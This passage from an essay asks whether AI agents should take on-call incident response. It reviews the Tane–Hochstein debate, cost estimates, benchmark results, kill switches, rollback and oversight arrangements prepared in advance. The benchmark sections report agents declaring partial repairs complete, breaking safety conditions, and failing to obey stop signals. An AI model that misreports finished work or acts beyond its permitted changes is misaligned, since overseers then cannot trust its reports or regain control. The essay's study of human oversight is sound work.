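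Closing the checkout looks like a good first action in the shop's outage, because it stops the double charges whatever their cause. Telling the agent to "fix the payments" is riskier, because the agent may be contributing to the problem.

### Should agents respond first?

Companies that run online services usually have engineers take turns being on call, so that somebody responds when the service fails at night. The software engineer Boris Tane wants AI agents to take over this job. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) quotes his argument and disputes it.

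Tane argues that agents can already do most on-call work. He thinks they should investigate alerts, fix what they can and page a person only for "something genuinely novel", with the evidence assembled. He has started a company based on this idea, though he expects most teams not to adopt it. Others in the business agree, including Nawaz Dhandala, who runs a monitoring software company. He says on DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026) that he would give an agent the pager today but wouldn't have done so six months earlier.

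Dhandala's arrangement is more cautious than Tane's because a person has to approve the fix the agent writes. However, his 22 engineers release half a million lines of code a week and read almost none of it, so a tired engineer's approval at 3 a.m. may not add much protection.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, expects agents to repair many outages successfully. But to be useful, the agents need permission to act without asking, and he worries that they will one day try to repair a fault that is too complex for them and make it worse. People would join in only after several failed attempts, and would have to understand the original fault, the agents' changes and the agents themselves all at once. They may even have to work against the agents, which would still be trying to repair the fault.

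Hochstein uses Ashby's law to explain why this is hard to avoid. The complexity that lets a controller handle many kinds of trouble also makes its failures hard for people to understand. He doubts that better models will solve this, because he expects their behaviour to become more complex without becoming more human.

People can make an outage worse too, as they did at Knight, so the comparison should be with tired engineers rather than perfect ones. Suppose an outage costs a company £100 a minute. An engineer takes 15 minutes to get to a computer and 30 to repair the fault, which costs £4,500. Now suppose an agent tries first and repairs 64% of faults within ten minutes. When it fails, the engineer starts ten minutes late and needs X minutes to clear up. The expected cost is

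0.64 × 1,000 + 0.36 × (2,500 + 100X) = 1,540 + 36X

This stays below £4,500 until X reaches about 82 minutes. The agent can therefore make the engineer's job more than twice as long when it fails and still save money on average, which is a good argument for Tane. But if one failed repair in ten also destroys records worth £50,000, the expected cost rises by £1,800 and the limit on X falls to about 32 minutes. The agent then saves money on average only if its failures barely lengthen the engineer's job. So the dispute depends more on how much damage agents do when they fail, and whether they notice the failure, than on how often they succeed.

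### How agents have done in tests

Agents have improved quickly at repairing single faults. In May 2026, Clark and colleagues reported success rates of 40.4% to 78.5% on 90 simulated failures. By October, the software company Cognition had reported a perfect score on a smaller set of 17 faults from the same project (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing Devin Oncall*). With so few faults, that score is still statistically consistent with a failure rate of up to about 16%. Rachleff and colleagues, who sell the product, concede that real systems are messier and that agents still stop at the first plausible cause.

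*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 20 tasks on realistic business software. Agents had an hour to restore the service while traffic continued. To pass, the repair had to survive checks such as a restart, and the agent could change only what the task allowed. The best configuration passed 64.3% of the time.

The agents were fast, typically taking the first correct step after 3.3 minutes, but many then misjudged whether they had finished. They carried out every step of the correct repair in 1,638 runs, but only 59% of those runs passed. In about half of the failed runs, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, and in nearly all the others it broke a safety condition, sometimes by changing a setting it had already corrected. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the pass rate for eight of the models only from 39.2% to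 43.8%, and more than doubled the cost.

In Fu and colleagues' tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the correct repair in 595 runs, and in 549 of those (92%) they declared the job complete. This is the study's most worrying result for Tane's proposal, because an agent that treats the job as finished has no reason to page a person. The agents had no way to page anyone during the test, so it doesn't show how they would have used a pager.

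An agent can also find the fault but choose the wrong fix. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026), the strongest models named the faulty service at least 91.4% of the time but chose a valid recovery action in at most 60.3% of cases. Knight's staff similarly knew which system was misbehaving but chose the wrong remedy.

The test closest to a chaotic situation comes from *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026). It introduced about 60 faults in an hour, with up to 11 active at once, and each fault lasted between four and twelve minutes. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. The effect of errors and delays on users ranged from 77% to 150% of the effect when nothing was done, and seven of the 19 combinations of method and model did worse than inaction.

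That supports Hochstein somewhat, but the evidence has limits. Tian and colleagues tested two cheaper models on a small budget, and a stronger one might do much better. One method that seems to have changed nothing still scored 93% and 99%, so differences of a few points may be noise. A simple set of prewritten rules also did worse than inaction, at 111%, so a response written in advance won't necessarily help.

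Direct comparisons with people are rare. In one cited by Fu and colleagues, human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults in live databases, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method.

Some practitioners would therefore give agents only read access during an incident. Beth Adele Long, a consultant on software incidents, favours this in an interview with Salter (2026), *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*. She thinks any access "powerful enough to be useful" is also likely to be dangerous, and that people in a confusing incident shouldn't have to undo strange decisions an agent made at great speed. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes a similar division of labour there. He says Claude is excellent at reading logs but struggles to tell causes from coincidences.

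### Stopping fast or widely spread agents

Irreversible actions are one reason to doubt kill switches and rollbacks, as *Regulating AI Agents* warns, but speed and spread raise further doubts.

A slow stop is far better than none. Knight's system made about 1,500 trades a second, so a person who took two minutes to press a stop button would have let through about 180,000 trades. But at the average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $20 million instead of $460 million. When two minutes is too long, software has to trigger the stop, as it did at CME.

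Spread is harder to deal with. Suppose a company runs 200 agents, and each one independently has a 99% chance of obeying a stop signal. The chance that all of them stop is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The company can avoid this problem by blocking something that all the agents need. CME didn't have to find and stop every trading program, because every E-mini trade had to go through its exchange. Likewise, the shop's payment company could refuse every payment request from the shop, however many agents were sending them.

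This works only where such a shared point exists. CME's pause couldn't stop trading in individual shares on other exchanges, and stopping an agent with accounts at ten outside companies may take ten separate actions.

Rollback is more limited. The exchanges could cancel trades after the flash crash because they kept the records and had authority over them. But a trader who had bought shares in a cancelled trade and already sold them elsewhere could end up owing shares they didn't have. Similarly, the shop can refund double payments but can't recall a parcel it has already shipped.

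The doubts about stop buttons are therefore partly right. People can usually stop a fast agent if they automate the stop, and they can usually stop a spread-out agent if its actions pass through a point they control. They can't count on undoing what an agent has already done, which is a reason to stop it early.

### What people have to prepare beforehand

Nearly everything that would have helped Knight had to be in place before 9:30 that morning. One of its accounts had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the trading system. If the unwanted positions grew steadily, they passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic stop at $2 million, or even at $200 million, would have prevented nearly all of the loss without anyone having to predict that a server would be missed.

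Preparation should start from the harm rather than the cause. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after it accidentally used test data in live trading. It fixed that problem but, as the SEC complained, didn't consider whether it could stop other kinds of mistaken orders.

The shop's owner can prepare in the same way. They can set the checkout to close automatically if, say, five customers are charged twice within ten minutes, and authorize a named person to close it sooner without asking anyone. The means of closing the checkout must work without the agent, because the agent may be what is failing. The shop also needs a backup that the agent can't delete and a chronological record of the agent's changes that the agent can't edit.

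The owner can reduce the risk in Hochstein's scenario by limiting the agent's attempts. For example, the agent might investigate freely and restart a service once, but stop and page the owner if the service hasn't recovered within five minutes. Software outside the agent should check completed orders to determine whether the service has recovered, because agents often wrongly conclude that they have finished. For serious outages, the software could page the owner at the start, which means some lost sleep but avoids the delay. When a person takes over, the agent should lose its ability to make changes so that they don't work against each other.

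So even in a chaotic situation, oversight depends partly on arrangements made in advance. The owner still doesn't know why the checkout has failed, but they know how to close it, who may do so and what closing it will cost. These arrangements can be wrong, as a five-second pause might be on a day of major news. The person in charge must therefore be free to depart from them, for instance by keeping the checkout closed after the automatic stop ends.

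A stop that nobody has tried may not work. The owner could close the checkout at a quiet time, try to place an order and check with the payment company that no new charges are getting through. They should also practise reopening it, because half-finished orders may fail or go through twice when the checkout comes back.
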